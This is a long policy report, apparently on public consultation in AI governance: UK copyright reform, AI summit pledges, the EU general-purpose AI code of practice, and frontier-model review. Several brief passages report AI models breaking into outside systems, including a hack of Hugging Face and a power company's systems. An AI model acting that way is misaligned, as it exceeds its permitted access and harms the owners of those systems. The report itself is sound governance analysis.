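The creative industries defeated the 2022 plan without a series of votes in the Lords or a legal duty on ministers to report. Their opposition alone might therefore have stopped the opt-out too, but the comparison is rough, because the earlier plan gave copyright owners no way to refuse and so was easier to attack.

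On 7 May 2025 the government had proposed its own clauses requiring an economic assessment and a report within 12 months. After the defeats, peers accepted a government compromise that shortened the deadline to nine months and added a progress statement after six, according to Foot Anstey's *UK Parliament passes Data (Use and Access) Bill following parliamentary “ping-pong”*. Section 135 of the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 required ministers to assess the economic effect of all four options on copyright owners and AI developers. Section 136 required a report with proposals on technical standards, access to data, disclosure, licensing and enforcement, covering models developed abroad as well as in Britain.

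The Act became law on 19 June 2025, four weeks after Kyle's admission, so it did not cause his change of mind. But without it, ministers could have dropped the opt-out without explaining why or publishing an assessment of the alternatives. They published the explanation and the assessment on 18 March 2026, the last day allowed. The duty also forced them to admit that the evidence on copyright's effect on AI development in Britain was "limited and uncertain", which weakened the case for any of the reforms.

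The government most likely dropped the opt-out because creators made it politically damaging and developers made it seem pointless, while the Lords forced ministers to say so early. Ministers have reasons to exaggerate how well they listen, but Nandy called starting with a preferred option "a mistake", and politicians seldom admit mistakes just for effect.

### Blocked, not replaced

On the day of the report, Kendall announced that the government "no longer has a preferred option" (UK Parliament, *Copyright and AI Progress*, 2026). She did not adopt the option that 81% of respondents had chosen. The government feared that applying British copyright rules to models trained abroad would lead some companies to withdraw their products from Britain, including those that local start-ups build on. The consultation led the government to reject the broad exception for the time being, but not to adopt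 another option.

The existing law therefore stayed in force. That suited respondents better than the 10% support for "no change" suggests, because many who chose licensing thought the law already required it. But they had no way to find out whose work a company had used. Over 90% of those who answered the question on disclosure wanted developers to disclose their sources. Ministers promised only to develop best practice with industry and to watch how transparency rules worked elsewhere.

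The government did agree with most respondents on a smaller matter. It proposed to abolish the protection that British law has given since 1988 to some works that computers create without a human author.

Neither side regarded the question as closed. PPA, the magazine publishers' association, welcomed the government's retreat but warned that it had not ruled out future exceptions. In its report, the government raised the possibility of a narrower exception for scientific research and promised to gather more evidence first. The law that technology firms had told the government was too restrictive stayed in place, with no date for changing it.

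Kendall and Nandy concluded that the government should not have named a preferred option. Not naming one may spare them trouble next time, but they could then present almost any decision as a response to what people said, because there would be no stated preference to compare it with.

Kendall had promised a consultation in the summer of 2026 on digital replicas (AI copies of a person's voice or face) and an interim report in the autumn from a new taskforce on labelling AI-generated content. In July Kanishka Narayan became the first Cabinet-level AI minister, with no mention of intellectual property in his role, according to World IP Review's *No mention of IP as Narayan becomes UK’s first Cabinet-level AI Minister*. By August more than 10,000 people had signed a petition for compulsory disclosure of training data, and the government replied that it would look at best practice.

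The consultation on digital replicas had not opened by 13 October. In a letter to ministers that day, *AI and copyright* (House of Commons, 2026), Dinenage asked when it would open, what progress the taskforce had made, and which department was now in charge of AI and copyright.

Australia has also reconsidered a copyright exception for AI training. It ruled one out in October 2025, but a year later a leaked plan showed that it was considering one with an opt-out, according to IBTimes UK's *Australia Weighs the AI Copyright Exemption Britain Scrapped* (2026).

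British courts may now act before ministers do. In 2025 the High Court held that Stability AI's image generator was not an illegal copy of Getty Images' photographs, because there was no evidence that the model contained them. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, but Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions* says the ruling will probably leave much undecided. In December 2024 the government had argued that creators and AI companies could not wait for judges to settle the law, but by March 2026 it was waiting for the courts itself.

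## AI summits and what becomes of their pledges

The British government had to publish its reasons on copyright because Parliament had set it a deadline. No parliament oversees an international AI summit, so the governments and companies that sign a summit text decide for themselves how much of it to carry out. The main series has had four summits, in Britain (2023), South Korea (2024), France (2025) and India (2026).

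### From the agenda to the signature

The host of each summit chooses the subject and draws up the guest list months ahead. Officials from participating countries then negotiate a declaration, and the wording is nearly settled by the time ministers arrive. Governments sign the declaration, and companies may sign separate promises negotiated with officials. The summits have no permanent secretariat to follow up on those promises, so the next host may review them or move on to something else.

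Outsiders have their best chance of influencing a summit early, when they can persuade the host to add a theme and so put it in front of every delegation. Later, a group that dislikes a paragraph has to find a government willing to object to it, and the group usually hasn't seen the draft. Companies have more influence because they can refuse any promise they dislike and officials need their signatures. At the event, campaigners can win press coverage but have little chance of changing the text. Afterwards they can help by comparing what the signatories promised with what they did.

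Hosts seldom publish drafts, so researchers can't compare draft and final versions as they do with environmental reviews.

### Four summits

| Summit | Who backed the main text | Who held back | What came out of it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | 28 countries and the EU | China, from a separate plan for governments to test models | AI safety institutes; an international scientific report |
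| Seoul, May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | China | Companies' published safety frameworks; a network of safety institutes |
| Paris, February 2025 | About 60 signatories | The US and the UK | A foundation for public-interest AI |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | More than 80 countries | No leading AI country | A voluntary declaration on AI's benefits and security |

Britain limited the first summit to the risks of frontier AI, the most capable general-purpose models. It invited about 150 ministers, executives and researchers, but only a handful of campaign groups. More than 100 organisations and individuals complained in an open letter that the people AI would affect most had been shut out, but the agenda did not change. In the summit's declaration, governments including the US and China acknowledged that frontier AI could cause catastrophic harm.

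Britain and the US announced their AI safety institutes, which test models for governments, in the week of the summit. The summit probably affected the timing of both announcements more than the decisions to create the institutes. Britain already had a taskforce doing similar work, and the American institute followed from an executive order that President Biden had signed days earlier. The summit had more influence on the scientific report, which the governments there commissioned and asked the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio to lead. Companies also agreed that governments should be able to test new models before release, but Politico reported in April 2024 that most of the leading developers had not yet given the British institute that access.

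In Seoul, 16 companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework before the Paris summit, setting out the level at which a model's risks would become intolerable and how the company would keep them below that level. If a company could not do so, it would not develop or deploy the model. TVC News reported that governments and companies also agreed that the Paris summit would set risk thresholds as red lines for AI.

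The Paris summit didn't define any, so the promise made in Seoul did not bind the next host. CSIS's *France's AI Action Summit* describes how President Macron moved the series from safety to "action", meaning the adoption of AI. The columnist Parmy Olson, who sharply criticized the summit's statement as vague, noted that he also announced €109 billion of investment in AI. Knott, in *Paris AI Summit summary*, points out that the signatories did not mention the scientific report that Bletchley had commissioned. They commended the two earlier summits and "noted" the companies' commitments.

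The Brussels Times' *Paris Summit* (2025) reports that fifty-eight signatories initially backed the Paris summit's statement. Britain refused to sign because it thought the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not address national security. The United States also refused, and its vice-president, JD Vance, warned delegates against over-regulation (ITPro, *UK and US reject Paris AI summit agreement*). Within months both countries had dropped the word "safety" from the names of their institutes, which became the AI Security Institute in Britain and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in the United States.

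The US did sign the declaration in New Delhi, along with more than 80 other countries, according to MeriTalk's *US Backs New Delhi AI Pact Emphasizing Innovation, Voluntary Safeguards* (2026). The signatories stressed "industry-led voluntary measures", wording that MeriTalk found close to the Trump administration's position. The White House's *U.S. Promotes AI Adoption, Sovereignty, and Exports at India AI Impact Summit* (2026) lists the rejection of global governance among the themes of the American speech there. The US could reject global governance and still sign because the declaration committed its signatories to little.

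Like an agreement rate, a count of signatures depends on how easy the text is to accept. The number of countries signing roughly tripled between Bletchley and New Delhi. Part of the increase came from inviting more countries, but the text had also become easier to accept.

### The consultation before Paris

In the autumn of 2024 the French organisers consulted the public on what the summit should do. Several partners ran the consultation, including the online consultation company Make.org, the university Sciences Po and the AI governance non-profit The Future Society. More than 10,000 people took part on Make.org's platform, where they proposed one-sentence ideas and voted on other people's. About 200 experts and organisations took part separately. The partners published the results in December, two months before the summit.

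The public liked the use of AI in medicine and science but worried about disinformation. The organisations made more specific demands, including clear risk thresholds and a way to hold companies to earlier promises. The final statement reflects some of these wishes much better than others.

| What participants wanted | What the signatories agreed |
|---|---|
| AI that serves the public interest | A priority, backed by a new foundation, Current AI, with an initial $400 million |
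| Less environmental damage | A priority, and part of the statement's title, but no limit on energy use |
| Action on disinformation | A general promise to keep addressing the risk |
| Risk thresholds | Nothing |
| A way to check companies' earlier promises | A sentence noting that the promises exist |

Public-interest AI was one of five themes the French government had chosen before the consultation opened, so it would probably have featured anyway. The demands that went further than the host's plans had almost no visible effect. Similarly, the Brussels transport panel's ideas fared best when the government already held them.

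France may have been unable to do much more. The text it consulted on needed the consent of dozens of other governments, so French officials convinced by the answers would still have had to persuade the other governments. The consultation could have changed what France proposed, but France published no opening draft that would show whether it did.

### Checking the companies

The fullest check on voluntary promises covers an earlier set, the eight commitments that 16 companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 on matters such as testing models, securing them against theft and reporting their limitations. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, split these into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken word for word from the text. They searched each company's own published documents up to the end of 2024 and gave it a point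 for each indicator if they found enough evidence.

The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83%, and Apple lowest, at 13%. On protecting model weights, which a thief would need to copy a model, the average was 17%, and 11 companies scored zero.

A zero doesn't prove that a company broke its promise, because companies had mostly not agreed to publish evidence and have good reason to keep security measures secret. Some, such as Adobe and Salesforce, also had less reason to guard model weights because they were not mainly model developers. It is also unclear whether the pledges led to the high scores, since OpenAI might have done the same things without promising anything. Wang and colleagues recommend that companies report publicly, perhaps six months after signing, on what they did and whether the commitment changed it.

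Twenty companies promised at the Seoul summit to publish safety frameworks. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) found that 12 had done so, so eight apparently had not. The researchers, from the non-profit SaferAI, scored the 12 frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria covered how a company identifies, analyses and reduces risks, and who inside the company is responsible.

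SaferAI scored the frameworks that companies had promised in Seoul to publish. Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, and Cohere lowest, at 8%, with a median of 18%. A company that matched the best practice of its rivals on every criterion would have scored 54%, so the low scores aren't due only to an impossible standard. But the scores don't measure compliance with the Seoul pledge, which was to publish a framework, not to meet SaferAI's criteria. A good framework is also no evidence that the company follows it.

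Few outsiders have been able to test that. The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, the successor to the report commissioned at Bletchley, attributes this partly to scarce public information and the lack of any standard for external audits. It also notes that the frameworks typically contain no numerical risk thresholds. This weakens the most important promise made in Seoul, to stop if a model's risks became intolerable, because a company that defines "intolerable" only in words can usually argue that its model has not reached that point.

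In March 2025 Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro without the usual document describing its safety tests, which it published some weeks later. In August, 60 British parliamentarians accused the company of violating the Seoul commitments. Google replied that it was keeping its promises, and no official body was responsible for deciding who was right.

### What the G7 and G20 record adds

Researchers have checked the promises of older summits for decades. The G7 and G20 groups of large economies publish long communiqués, and research groups at the University of Toronto select some of the commitments and score each member: 1 if it complied fully, 0 if it complied partly and −1 if it did not comply. They average the scores and convert the result s to a percentage:

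compliance = 50 × (s + 1)

Suppose four G7 members comply fully with a pledge (+1 each), two comply partly (0) and one does nothing (−1). The average score is (4 + 0 − 1) / 7 = 0.43, which is about 71% compliance on a scale where −1 is 0% and +1 is 100%. On this measure, G7 members have kept roughly three-quarters of the commitments studied, and G20 members slightly fewer.

The economists George von Furstenberg and Joseph Daniels got a much lower figure, about a third, for the economic promises the G7 made from 1975 to 1989. They looked mainly at results, such as whether inflation had fallen as promised, whereas the Toronto groups look mainly at what governments did. A government can pass the law it promised and still miss the target. Neither method shows whether the government would have acted without a summit.

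Comparing the AI companies' 53% with the G7's three-quarters is also misleading because the scoring rules differ. On the Toronto scale, a government that half-keeps every promise gets 50%. Wang and colleagues gave no half marks, so a company that half-satisfied every indicator would get zero. The G7 record does suggest that someone has to check regularly whether promises are kept. The G7 has started to do this for AI by letting developers that follow its Hiroshima code of conduct file reports through the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies, but the developers write the reports themselves.

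### Two agreements in late 2026

Macron hosted another meeting on 9 November 2026, outside the main series. About 50 people joined by video, including the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic, according to *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026). The meeting produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. President Trump and the leaders of six companies had already signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on 29 September. "Super Intelligence" is his administration's name for AI.

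| | Paris Call | White House Accord |
|---|---|---|
| Signatories | Governments, companies and a few civil society groups | Trump and six companies: Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX) |
| Main promises | Shared evaluation methods, incident reporting, shutdown mechanisms, protection for whistleblowers | Internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor, oversight by a board committee |
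| Deadlines | None | 31 December 2026 and 31 January 2027 |
| Outside testing | "Where appropriate" | An auditor whom each company hires |
| Body with power to enforce it | None | None |

The Paris Call is broader. Developers promised to be able to shut models down even during training and internal use, and the signatories agreed to publish the non-sensitive findings of their evaluations. But many of the promises are qualified. Developers will support independent evaluation "as appropriate and consistent with existing practices", and the signatories will explore "whether a cooperation mechanism would help" with sharing news of incidents. They also set no shared limits on risk.

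Published versions of the Paris declaration differed in both signatories and wording. Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) listed six countries, ten companies and four civil society signatories, and invited more. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, now including Britain and Japan, but only nine companies, without the Japanese developer Sakana AI. The Dutch text and Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) both include "verification" among the areas needing urgent results, but the Canadian version does not. The Canadian government may have posted an earlier draft, in which case officials were still changing the wording very late. Neither list included the US, China, Google or Meta, although the American treasury secretary had taken part.

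The two-page Accord sets out four layers of control, from monitoring models to a committee of independent directors (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). It had no dates at first. The White House task force on AI adopted a charter in October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*) and agreed dates with the companies on 3 December. By the end of the year, each company must form an internal safety team, hire an auditor and announce a timetable for technical controls. By 31 January, minimum standards for those controls must be in place, and each company will "aim" to have its board committee review compliance, according to *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post.

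These dates make the Accord easier to check than the Paris Call. On 1 January a journalist can ask each company who its auditor is. But the pledges remain voluntary, and there is no deadline for the auditors to finish (Stan, 2026, *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*). None of the four layers requires a company to publish its auditor's findings, so a company could meet every deadline and leave the public no better informed about whether its controls work.

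Enforcement would have to come from existing laws. Trump called the Accord "morally binding", and the White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*). Asked about misuse, Trump named the Justice Department, the FBI and the CIA, but not the Federal Trade Commission, which can sue companies for deceiving the public and could in principle treat a broken promise as deception. Andrew Ferguson, who became the commission's chair in 2025, is a vice-chair of the task force, but a government that describes the arrangement as self-policing seems unlikely to bring such a case. Axios took a similar view of the terms (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*).

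The Paris Call depends on national regulators. Its signatories promise to comply with safety standards that "competent national authorities" set or recognise, so the promise adds little in a country without such standards. In the EU, regulators can enforce the AI Act against companies that sell there, whether or not they signed the Call. Private plaintiffs can also sue AI companies. OpenAI faces a class action over its AI's hack of the software platform Hugging Face, but according to Duball's account, the plaintiffs rely on a computer fraud statute, not on any pledge.

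Neither the Paris Call nor the White House agreement followed a public consultation. Four civil society bodies signed the Paris Call, among them Bengio's LawZero and SaferAI, whose head co-wrote the study of safety frameworks. At the White House, only officials and executives took part. Events probably did more than advice to bring about the White House agreement. It came after a series of incidents in which models had broken into outside systems, and companies specifically promised to prevent such break-ins.

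### The case for summits

Critics of the declarations can overlook the organisations that summits set up, which later summits can build on. Before 2023 no government had an institute that tested frontier models. The institutes now have an international network, which governments agreed to create in Seoul, and the signatories of the Paris Call want to use it to make test results comparable between countries.

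The scientific report is useful in a similar way. It gives governments that disagree about regulation a common account of the evidence, written by independent experts, which they don't need to commission again for each negotiation. Summits also bring together officials who would otherwise seldom meet. China and the US both signed the Bletchley Declaration when they agreed on little else in technology policy.

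The safety frameworks that companies pledged at Seoul are the strongest evidence that summit pledges can affect policy, because the EU has since turned something like them into law. Companies that sign the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI must write a safety framework, and regulators can use it when they enforce the AI Act. Companies that had prepared one for Seoul had less work to do, and EU drafters could study real examples. The EU had been working on the AI Act since before Bletchley, so the legal duty can't be credited to the summits.

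Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can give the illusion of action while a company changes nothing. Critics also fear that pledges will replace law. The American record gives this fear some support, since Trump continues to oppose federal legislation and Duball describes the Accord as a stopgap for it. Its signatories accepted, however, that it might eventually make sense to write the measures into law. If Congress did so, it could build on existing auditors and standards, though the companies would have designed them.

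Switzerland plans to host the next AI summit in Geneva in 2027. It could ask all the companies that signed in Seoul to show what they have done since, which neither France nor India did.

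## Drafting rules together: the EU code of practice for general-purpose AI

The promises that companies made at the AI summits had no legal backing. The EU has also asked AI companies to sign a voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI, but this code describes how to meet duties they already have under the AI Act.

General-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT, can do a wide range of tasks. Since 2 August 2025, the AI Act has required companies offering one in the EU to document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data, with some exemptions for open-source models. Providers of the most advanced models must also test them, assess and reduce "systemic risks", report serious incidents and protect the models from theft. The Act presumes that a model belongs in this group if its training took more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. Because these duties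 are broad, the Act called for a code to spell them out, and the AI Office, a unit of the European Commission, organised the drafting.

A company that signs the code can show that it complies with the AI Act by following it, while a company that doesn't sign has the same duties but must prove compliance in some other way. *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025), by the Dutch responsible-AI organisation ALLAI, describes the code as the default route. Participants in the drafting had more at stake than people who comment on a national AI strategy, because a company that got a sentence softened could lower the standard a regulator would accept.

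### How the drafting worked

The AI Office opened a consultation in July 2024 and received 427 submissions. Nearly 1,000 participants joined the opening meeting on 30 September, including model developers, firms that build on their models, copyright owners, academics and campaign groups, according to the European Commission's *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*.

The office appointed 13 outside experts to chair four working groups and write the text. Bengio chaired one group, and Marietje Schaake, a former member of the European Parliament, chaired another. According to the European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), the office chose them for their expertise and independence, including a lack of financial interests, and for a mix of gender and geography.

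The chairs published drafts in November 2024, December 2024 and March 2025. Participants had 14 days to comment on the first draft, 27 days over Christmas to comment on the second and 19 days to comment on the third. They sent 354 written submissions on the first draft and 336 on the second. They could also speak at working group meetings, question the chairs and answer polls, according to the European Commission's *Second Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2024).

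Companies that make general-purpose models also met the chairs in separate workshops, the first on 23 October 2024, three weeks before the first draft was published. According to the European Commission's *Commission publishes first draft of General-Purpose Artificial Intelligence Code of Practice* (2024), the November draft drew on that workshop and the written consultation. The working groups discussed the draft only afterwards. As in American rulemaking, some of the influence on the text probably came before there was a proposal to compare it with.

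The Act had set a deadline of 2 May 2025. The Commission published the final code ten weeks late, on 10 July, about three weeks before the duties took effect.

### Four provisions in four versions

| Provision | November 2024 | December 2024 | March 2025 | Final, July 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Systemic risks that every provider of an advanced model must assess | Six, including discrimination | Five, including discrimination | Four; discrimination optional | Four; discrimination an example to consider |
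| Outside evaluation before release | "Sufficient" testing | Only for new risks or where the company lacks expertise | Harder to avoid | Required, with two exemptions |
| Copyright | Three measures in 12 parts | 11 measures | Six measures | Five measures |
| Publishing safety documents | Yes, with redactions | Encouraged, with redactions | Only where necessary to assess or reduce risk | Summaries, only where necessary |

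The European Commission's *First Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024) listed six systemic risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, automated AI research, manipulation and large-scale discrimination. In December the chairs merged automated AI research into loss of human oversight. In March they moved discrimination to a list of optional risks. The final list contains weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation.

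The chairs gave a legal reason for the change. The Act defines a systemic risk as one "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of the most advanced models. An old, simple model can also discriminate against job applicants, so discrimination doesn't qualify on a strict reading. They added that such risks were "better addressed through other parts of the AI Act" or through other laws, such as data protection rules.

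*Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), from the digital rights organisation CDT, disputes both points. The Act gives discrimination and privacy as examples of the risks these models pose. Most of its protections for fundamental rights apply to finished products, and a firm that builds a hiring tool on someone else's model can't easily correct that model's biases. CDT also cites research in which larger models were more prejudiced against African-American English even though they understood it better, which suggests that some discrimination does grow with capability.

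Campaigners won back part of what they had lost. Under the European Commission's final *Safety & Security Chapter*, companies must consider risks to fundamental rights, such as discrimination and privacy risks, when they look for systemic risks beyond the four it lists. But a risk still counts as systemic only if it is specific to advanced capabilities, and each company makes the first judgement about its own model.

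The chairs recorded respondents' disagreements over outside evaluation. In November they had proposed that companies ensure "sufficient independent expert testing" before releasing an advanced model. Developers objected that there were few qualified evaluators, that the testing could be unnecessary and onerous, and that the rule might turn into a system of official approval. Some respondents wanted the testing to be entirely voluntary, and others wanted a stricter rule. The chairs explained their compromise in the European Commission's *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2024). A company would need outside assessors only if it couldn't show that its model posed no additional risk compared with models already on the market, or if it lacked the expertise to judge. It could disagree with the assessors if it recorded this in its report.

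In March the chairs moved back towards the campaigners' position. The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, complained that the safeguards as a whole had been "considerably diluted" since November, but welcomed that companies would find it harder to exempt themselves from outside assessment.

The final text has two exemptions. One covers a model that is no riskier than an older one already judged safe. To qualify, it must score no higher, or only negligibly higher, on the relevant tests, so a model that sets new records generally can't use this exemption. The other covers a company that searches early for a qualified evaluator, for example with a public call lasting 20 business days, but finds none. The company must treat the missing evaluation as extra uncertainty when it decides whether the risks are acceptable, but it may still release the model.

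EU copyright law already has an opt-out exception like the one British ministers dropped. The code's copyright provisions changed less steadily. In November the chairs only encouraged companies to name a contact person for copyright owners. In December they made this a commitment and added a complaints procedure, which small firms could skip. In March they let companies refuse complaints that were unfounded or excessive, as the AI news site ActuIA reported. Owners ended up with a firmer right to complain than they had in the November draft.

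They lost on datasets that companies get from others. The December draft committed companies to seek assurances that a private dataset was lawful and to check samples of public ones. The chairs weakened this commitment in March and left it out of the final code. The European Commission's *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published* (2025) describes the March version as simpler and clearer. That may be true of the wording. The chairs merged several measures, so the fall from 11 to five overstates how much they removed. But a novelist whose book reached a developer through a third party's dataset lost a safeguard.

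### Which demands survive legal drafting

Lawmakers can adopt a demand only if they can turn it into a duty that someone can carry out and a regulator can check. Lake (2026), in *What Survives Legalisation?*, a master's thesis at Leiden University, tested this idea on the AI Act itself. Lake took 326 position papers that organisations had sent to the Commission in 2020, when it consulted on a policy paper about AI. Software sorted sentences by theme, such as rights, innovation or oversight, and grouped the papers into six clusters according to the themes they stressed. Lake then compared each cluster with the 2020 policy paper and with the law adopted in 2024, using cosine similarity:

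similarity = (a · b) / (|a| × |b|)

Here a and b are lists of the weights that each text gives to the themes. Suppose there are only two themes, oversight and innovation, and the law gives them weights of 0.9 and 0.1. A cluster with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 has a similarity to the law of about 0.89, and a cluster with weights of 0.2 and 0.8 has a similarity of about 0.35.

Between 2020 and 2024, similarity to the official text fell most in the clusters focused on industry and innovation, less in the one focused on rights, and least in the one focused on technical governance. Large firms and business associations made up about 70% of the industry cluster, so this is evidence against the idea that the best-resourced lobby simply won. Lake concludes that demands already phrased as workable duties survived, while broad ethical principles and strategic aims faded.

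As Lake acknowledges, similarity doesn't prove influence, and laws contain more about duties and authorities than policy papers do in any case. The measure also captures what a demand is about but not its direction. A company that wants less oversight and a campaign group that wants more can get the same score if both write mainly about oversight.

Outside evaluation fits Lake's explanation well, because its supporters were asking for a procedure. The chairs could specify who counts as an independent evaluator, when the company must start looking for one and how long a test should normally take. Discrimination fits less well, because it appeared in two drafts in a usable form. The chairs removed it because of how they read a definition, and CDT contested that reading.

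The December draft also contained performance indicators, which are a clear counterexample. One was the share of a company's identified risks for which it had defined an unacceptable level, with a target of 100%. This was among the easiest provisions to check, but the chairs dropped all the indicators in March, saying they had strengthened the reporting commitments instead. Legal form may limit what drafters can adopt, but these drafters still had plenty of choice.

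### The dispute over access

In April 2025 two campaign groups, Corporate Europe Observatory and LobbyControl, drew on interviews and lobbying papers to argue that large technology companies had used better access to weaken the code. Euronews (2025) quoted their claim that the companies "enjoyed structural advantages" and reported that the American mission to the EU had sent the Commission a letter opposing the code. The European Writers' Council's *EWC raises concerns of the Code of Practice procedures* (2025) made a similar complaint on behalf of authors who had taken part.

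Companies had the opposite complaint. In a confidential paper, Meta called the December draft "regulatory overreach" and a serious threat to AI innovation in the EU, according to Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*.

In June the two campaign groups turned to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. They alleged that consultancies the Commission had hired to support the drafting had conflicts of interest (Kroet, 2025, *Conflicted consultants influencing EU's AI Code*) and said that the Commission had not responded to their concerns (Table.Media, 2025, *GPAI Code of Conduct*). Later that month Nemitz and Oueslati (2025) wrote in *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice* that the Commission was giving a few leading American companies privileged access as the drafting neared its end.

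The Commission openly justified the separate workshops on the grounds that model providers were the code's "main addressees", and promised to share minutes with all participants. The Act gives this some support, since it lets the AI Office invite providers to help draw up a code, while civil society and academics "may support the process". The Commission also needed the companies' signatures, as summit hosts do. In March 2025 the chairs said they planned extra workshops for civil society and for firms that build on the models, but by then they had written three drafts.

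When the final code came out, the chairs of the safety chapter wrote that it incorporated feedback from providers, civil society and independent experts. They acknowledged "difficult trade-offs" and legal constraints, and called the chapter the best framework of its kind in the world.

The campaigners were right that developers had better access, but it is harder to establish whether that access changed the text. The changes on discrimination, publication, performance indicators and datasets reduced what companies had to do, while the rules on outside evaluation became stricter after December. The companies could have won their concessions without the workshops, because they also sent written comments and could refuse to sign.

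The last four months are the hardest to judge. In December the chairs attached notes explaining many of their changes, which is more than most governments in this report offered their respondents. But they published no draft between March and July, and the final safety chapter has no such notes. Outsiders can see that the commitment on datasets disappeared in this period, but not who asked for its removal.

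### Signatures and enforcement

The co-chairs of the European Parliament's working group on the AI Act endorsed the final code, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament AI Act working group co-chairs endorsed general-purpose AI code* (2025). The Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, then confirmed that following the code was an adequate way to show compliance with the Act.

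In early September 2026, *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*, from the European Commission, listed 21 full signatories, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon and Mistral. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter and called the copyright provisions an over-reach. Meta refused to sign, arguing that the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba were not listed either.

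This record is better than that of most voluntary texts, but it doesn't show that companies welcomed the content. Signing offered them simpler compliance and more legal certainty, and the Commission can take commitments under the code into account when it sets a fine. Meta still has to obey the Act, and xAI must show by other means that it meets the transparency and copyright duties.

The duties applied during the first year, but the Commission couldn't fine anyone for breaking them. It said it would treat signatories that had not yet carried out every commitment as acting in good faith. Since 2 August 2026 it has been able to demand documents, evaluate models, order changes and fine a provider up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Companies have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line.

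A month after these powers began, the Commission's page on the code mentioned no enforcement action. That is weak evidence of leniency, because an investigation can begin with unannounced requests for information. The AI Office may also lack staff. In July 2025 the chairs urged the Commission to expand its AI safety unit to 100 people and the whole team implementing the Act to 200. They had written the safety chapter for five to 15 companies, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the Act's computing threshold within a few years.

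Signatories now discuss how to apply the code in a taskforce that the AI Office chairs. The taskforce could settle many practical questions that the drafters left open, such as when an evaluator counts as qualified. It also gives companies a regular channel to the regulator that the campaign groups and authors from the working groups don't have. The chairs recommended regular reviews of the safety chapter, for example every two years, with input from independent experts and other interested groups.

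## Designing a consultation on frontier AI that has leverage

Independent chairs took more than nine months to write the EU's code of practice. A government that gets early access to a new frontier model may have 30 days to decide what to do about it, and a rival developer may release something similar in the meantime. Most of the consultation methods governments use for medicines or motorways are too slow for such a decision.

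Developers also know far more about their models than officials do. Americans for Responsible Innovation (2026) and other campaign groups wrote to Senate leaders in September that neither the public nor lawmakers had "any meaningful insight" into what the models could do. Some evidence about the models is dangerous to publish, because a report on how a model broke into a power company's systems would help anyone who wanted to do the same.

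When a panel votes on a new medicine, its vote informs a decision that the FDA has to make. An AI developer, however, can usually release a model unless someone intervenes. American officials had likened their plans for reviewing models to an "FDA for AI", but the executive order that President Trump signed on 2 June 2026 rules out mandatory licensing, according to Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order*. Later that month, the government nevertheless cut off public access to Anthropic's Fable model and asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to a small group of companies. The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) calls this licensing in all but name. The government has thus shown that it can stop a release, but it has published no procedure establishing who decides and on what evidence.

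### Nine design choices

Advice needs to reach the official who has to make the decision it concerns. The FDA's peptide panel advised one body while another decided, and advice on a frontier model could easily reach someone with no power to act on it. A government can prevent this by naming the decision and the person who will make it before it consults anyone. That person then takes the blame if things go wrong, and legislators usually have to grant the power first. The evidence for this comes from a handful of cases, not a systematic comparison.

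The question should offer options that the government could carry out. A panel that votes only on whether a model is "safe" leaves the official to decide what to do about the result. Commenters on American environmental reviews could ask for an alternative that the agency had already studied, and sometimes got it. For a new model, the options might be general release, release to a limited group, or a delay until the developer fixes a named fault. Staff need time to prepare each option, and in a short review that time may have to come from testing. The evidence for offering such options is better than for most of the other design choices, although it comes from the agencies themselves.

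Officials should also consult before they have settled on an answer. British ministers abandoned their preferred option on copyright only under heavy pressure. But when officials consult this early, outsiders have no stated preference to compare with the decision. Officials could therefore write down their provisional view, seal it and publish it later. The panel would not feel pressure to agree with it, and outsiders could eventually see whether the advice had changed anything. This approach is untested, and a cautious official could write a note too vague to be useful.

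Panel members who can't see the evidence can judge only the developer's account of it, and studies of voluntary pledges show how little outsiders can establish without access. The *FRONTIER Act*, a bill that Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in the House of Representatives in July 2026, shows how access might work. The largest developers would have to hire independent, government-licensed verification organisations and give them unredacted records and access to staff and systems. Developers could impose only narrow security rules, and verifiers would have to report any material limit on what they saw. Vetting panel members for such access takes time, keeps the panel small and stops members from consulting colleagues. There is little evidence yet that panels with access change more decisions.

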